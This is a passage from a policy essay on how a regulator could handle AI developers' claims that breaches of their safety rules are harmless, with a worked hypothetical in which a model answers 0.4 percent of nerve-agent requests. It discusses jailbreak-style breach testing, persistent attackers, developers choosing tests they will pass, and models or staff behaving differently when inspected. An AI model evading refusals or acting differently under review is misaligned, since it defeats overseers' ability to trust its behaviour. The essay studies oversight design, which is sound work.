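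The regulator could publish the rule, the breach rate, the test method and the argument for harmlessness, but leave out the prompts and answers. A small panel of outside experts with security clearance could read everything and publish its view. This doesn't fully replace open comment, because the most useful critic may be someone nobody thought to appoint.

### When relief ends

An exemption from a vehicle recall lasts indefinitely. That suits a seat belt, which stays much the same, but an AI developer can change its model every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

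A harmlessness grant should apply only to one version of the model and to the uses in the filing. It should end if the developer changes the model substantially, if the breach rate rises above a stated ceiling, or if someone finds a way to trigger the breach on demand. It should also have a fixed expiry date. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) is a useful template. It gave the self-driving truck company Aurora a conditional three-month waiver, to be reissued unless Aurora broke its terms or the agency found a safety deficiency.

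Short grant periods create more work for the regulator, which would handle 800 renewals a year if it had 200 three-month grants in force. A year is probably long enough for moderate deviations, provided the developer must report any event that would end the grant early. At renewal, the burden of proof should not shift to the regulator, so that a developer can't keep a grant indefinitely just because the regulator lacks new evidence.

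### A worked petition

In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkfield has promised in its safety framework that its model will refuse requests for help making nerve agents. In a test with 5,000 such requests, the model answers 20, or 0.4 percent. Two of Larkfield's chemists find a serious mistake in every answer, and the company concludes that the answers are useless to a wrongdoer.

Larkfield reports the breach within 72 hours and adds a filter that blocks most questions on the subject. The filter also blocks about 1 in 2,000 legitimate chemistry questions, which annoys customers. A month later, Larkfield files a harmlessness claim and asks to remove the filter. It argues that the claim belongs in the moderate class because the answers don't work. The regulator puts the claim in the severe class because the class depends on what the rule is meant to prevent, not on the answers found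 so far.

The regulator publishes the filing without the prompts or answers and invites comments for 30 days. Meanwhile, a licensed laboratory writes 5,000 new requests and gets answers to 31 of them, or 0.62 percent. Chance could explain the difference from Larkfield's result. The laboratory's chemists find serious mistakes in 30 of the answers and disagree about the other one. The mistakes occur at different steps, so someone who collected several answers might be able to combine the correct parts.

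A university chemist comments that Larkfield asked its reviewers whether a beginner could use the answers, but a trained person might spot the mistakes and correct them. Like Tesla's test on a dry road, the review did not cover everything the rule was meant to prevent.

Larkfield's numbers are weak too. Its chemists found no useful answer among 20, but up to about 14 percent of such answers could be useful, which would be roughly one useful answer in 1,800 requests. A low breach rate does little to stop someone persistent, who would have about a 98 percent chance of getting at least one breach in 1,000 independent attempts.

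After reading all this, an official estimates a 70 percent chance that the answers are useless to a wrongdoer. The table shows the result under each design, given that estimate.

| Design | What decides the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer proves harmlessness | Whether 70 percent meets the standard of proof | Granted if the standard is "more likely than not", denied if it is 95 percent |
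| The developer decides and an auditor checks | Larkfield's own judgment | Larkfield removes the filter, and the auditor may object at the next audit |
| The regulator proves harm | Whether a 30 percent chance of harm is enough | Larkfield removes the filter, unless the law sets a very low standard |
| The burden varies | The 95 percent standard for severe cases | Denied, and the filter stays |

The standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden, because making the developer prove its claim would not by itself have kept the filter in place. But a uniform 95 percent standard would require Larkfield to commission a study even if the model had broken a rule against limericks, whereas a varying burden would require only a log entry in that case.

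The table also makes the two designs in which Larkfield doesn't have to persuade anyone look better than they should. If Larkfield had decided for itself, or if the regulator had needed to prove harm, there might have been no second test and no comment from the chemist. The official would then have based the estimate on Larkfield's 20 answers.

The denial is probably a mistake, in that the answers are probably useless, but it is still reasonable because the filter is a small burden compared with even a small chance of helping someone make a nerve agent. Larkfield can file again with better evidence. It could run about 75,000 requests to collect 300 answers, then have outside chemists judge what a trained person could do with them, separately and in combination. If the chemists found nothing useful, then probably no more than about 1 percent of such answers would help. Larkfield would also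 have to hire skilled attackers to try to get better answers out of the model.

### How the procedure can fail

**Backlogs.** Vehicle petitions show how easily claims pile up. The age of undecided claims is a better warning sign than their number, because an agency can keep the number low by deciding easy claims first. The regulator should publish the age of its oldest undecided severe claim. If most of its staff are working on minor claims, its reporting threshold is too low.

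A developer can avoid the procedure by saying that the model behaved as intended. OpenAI took a similar position on GPT-5.3-Codex when it denied that its framework required the extra safeguards. Sometimes the developer is right. But if reported deviations fall while complaints and outside test results stay the same, developers are probably relabelling deviations as intended behaviour. To check, the regulator can give the published rule and a sample of outputs to people who don't know the company's interpretation and ask them which outputs break the rule.

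Developers can also change a rule after their model breaks it. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but that wouldn't stop the developer from loosening a rule the week after a breach. The regulator should keep dated copies of the specification and judge each breach by the version in force at the time. It should be especially suspicious of a change made between the discovery of a breach and the filing, though breaches do sometimes reveal that a rule was badly written.

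Developers may choose tests that their systems will pass. The regulator can detect this by comparing developers' results with the repeat tests. If developers test honestly and file whatever they find, a repeat test should find a higher breach rate about half the time, and the probability that nine or more out of ten will do so is about 1 percent. Some of the gap may be innocent, because developers are more likely to file a claim when they happen to get a good result. The regulator should still rely on the repeat test.

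People, like models, can behave differently when inspected. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff temporarily change their practices, and of employees who censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places that leave no record. Unannounced requests for logs would help with the temporary changes but could make the self-censorship worse.

If the regulator removes so much from the published filings that outsiders have little to criticize, the comments will be general or stop arriving. A lack of comments is weak evidence of this, since many vehicle petitions attracted none either. A more direct test is to ask an expert who has seen only the public version what evidence would refute the claim that the violation is harmless. If the expert can't answer, the regulator has removed too much.

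An agency with too few staff to check claims of harmlessness will tend to repeat the company's reasoning in its decisions, which in effect lets companies excuse themselves. Warning signs include claims granted without an independent calculation, repeat tests that never take place, and a grant rate that rises whenever filings increase. Fees from developers could pay for more staff. Until the agency has them, it should accept fewer kinds of claim and require developers to fix all other violations.
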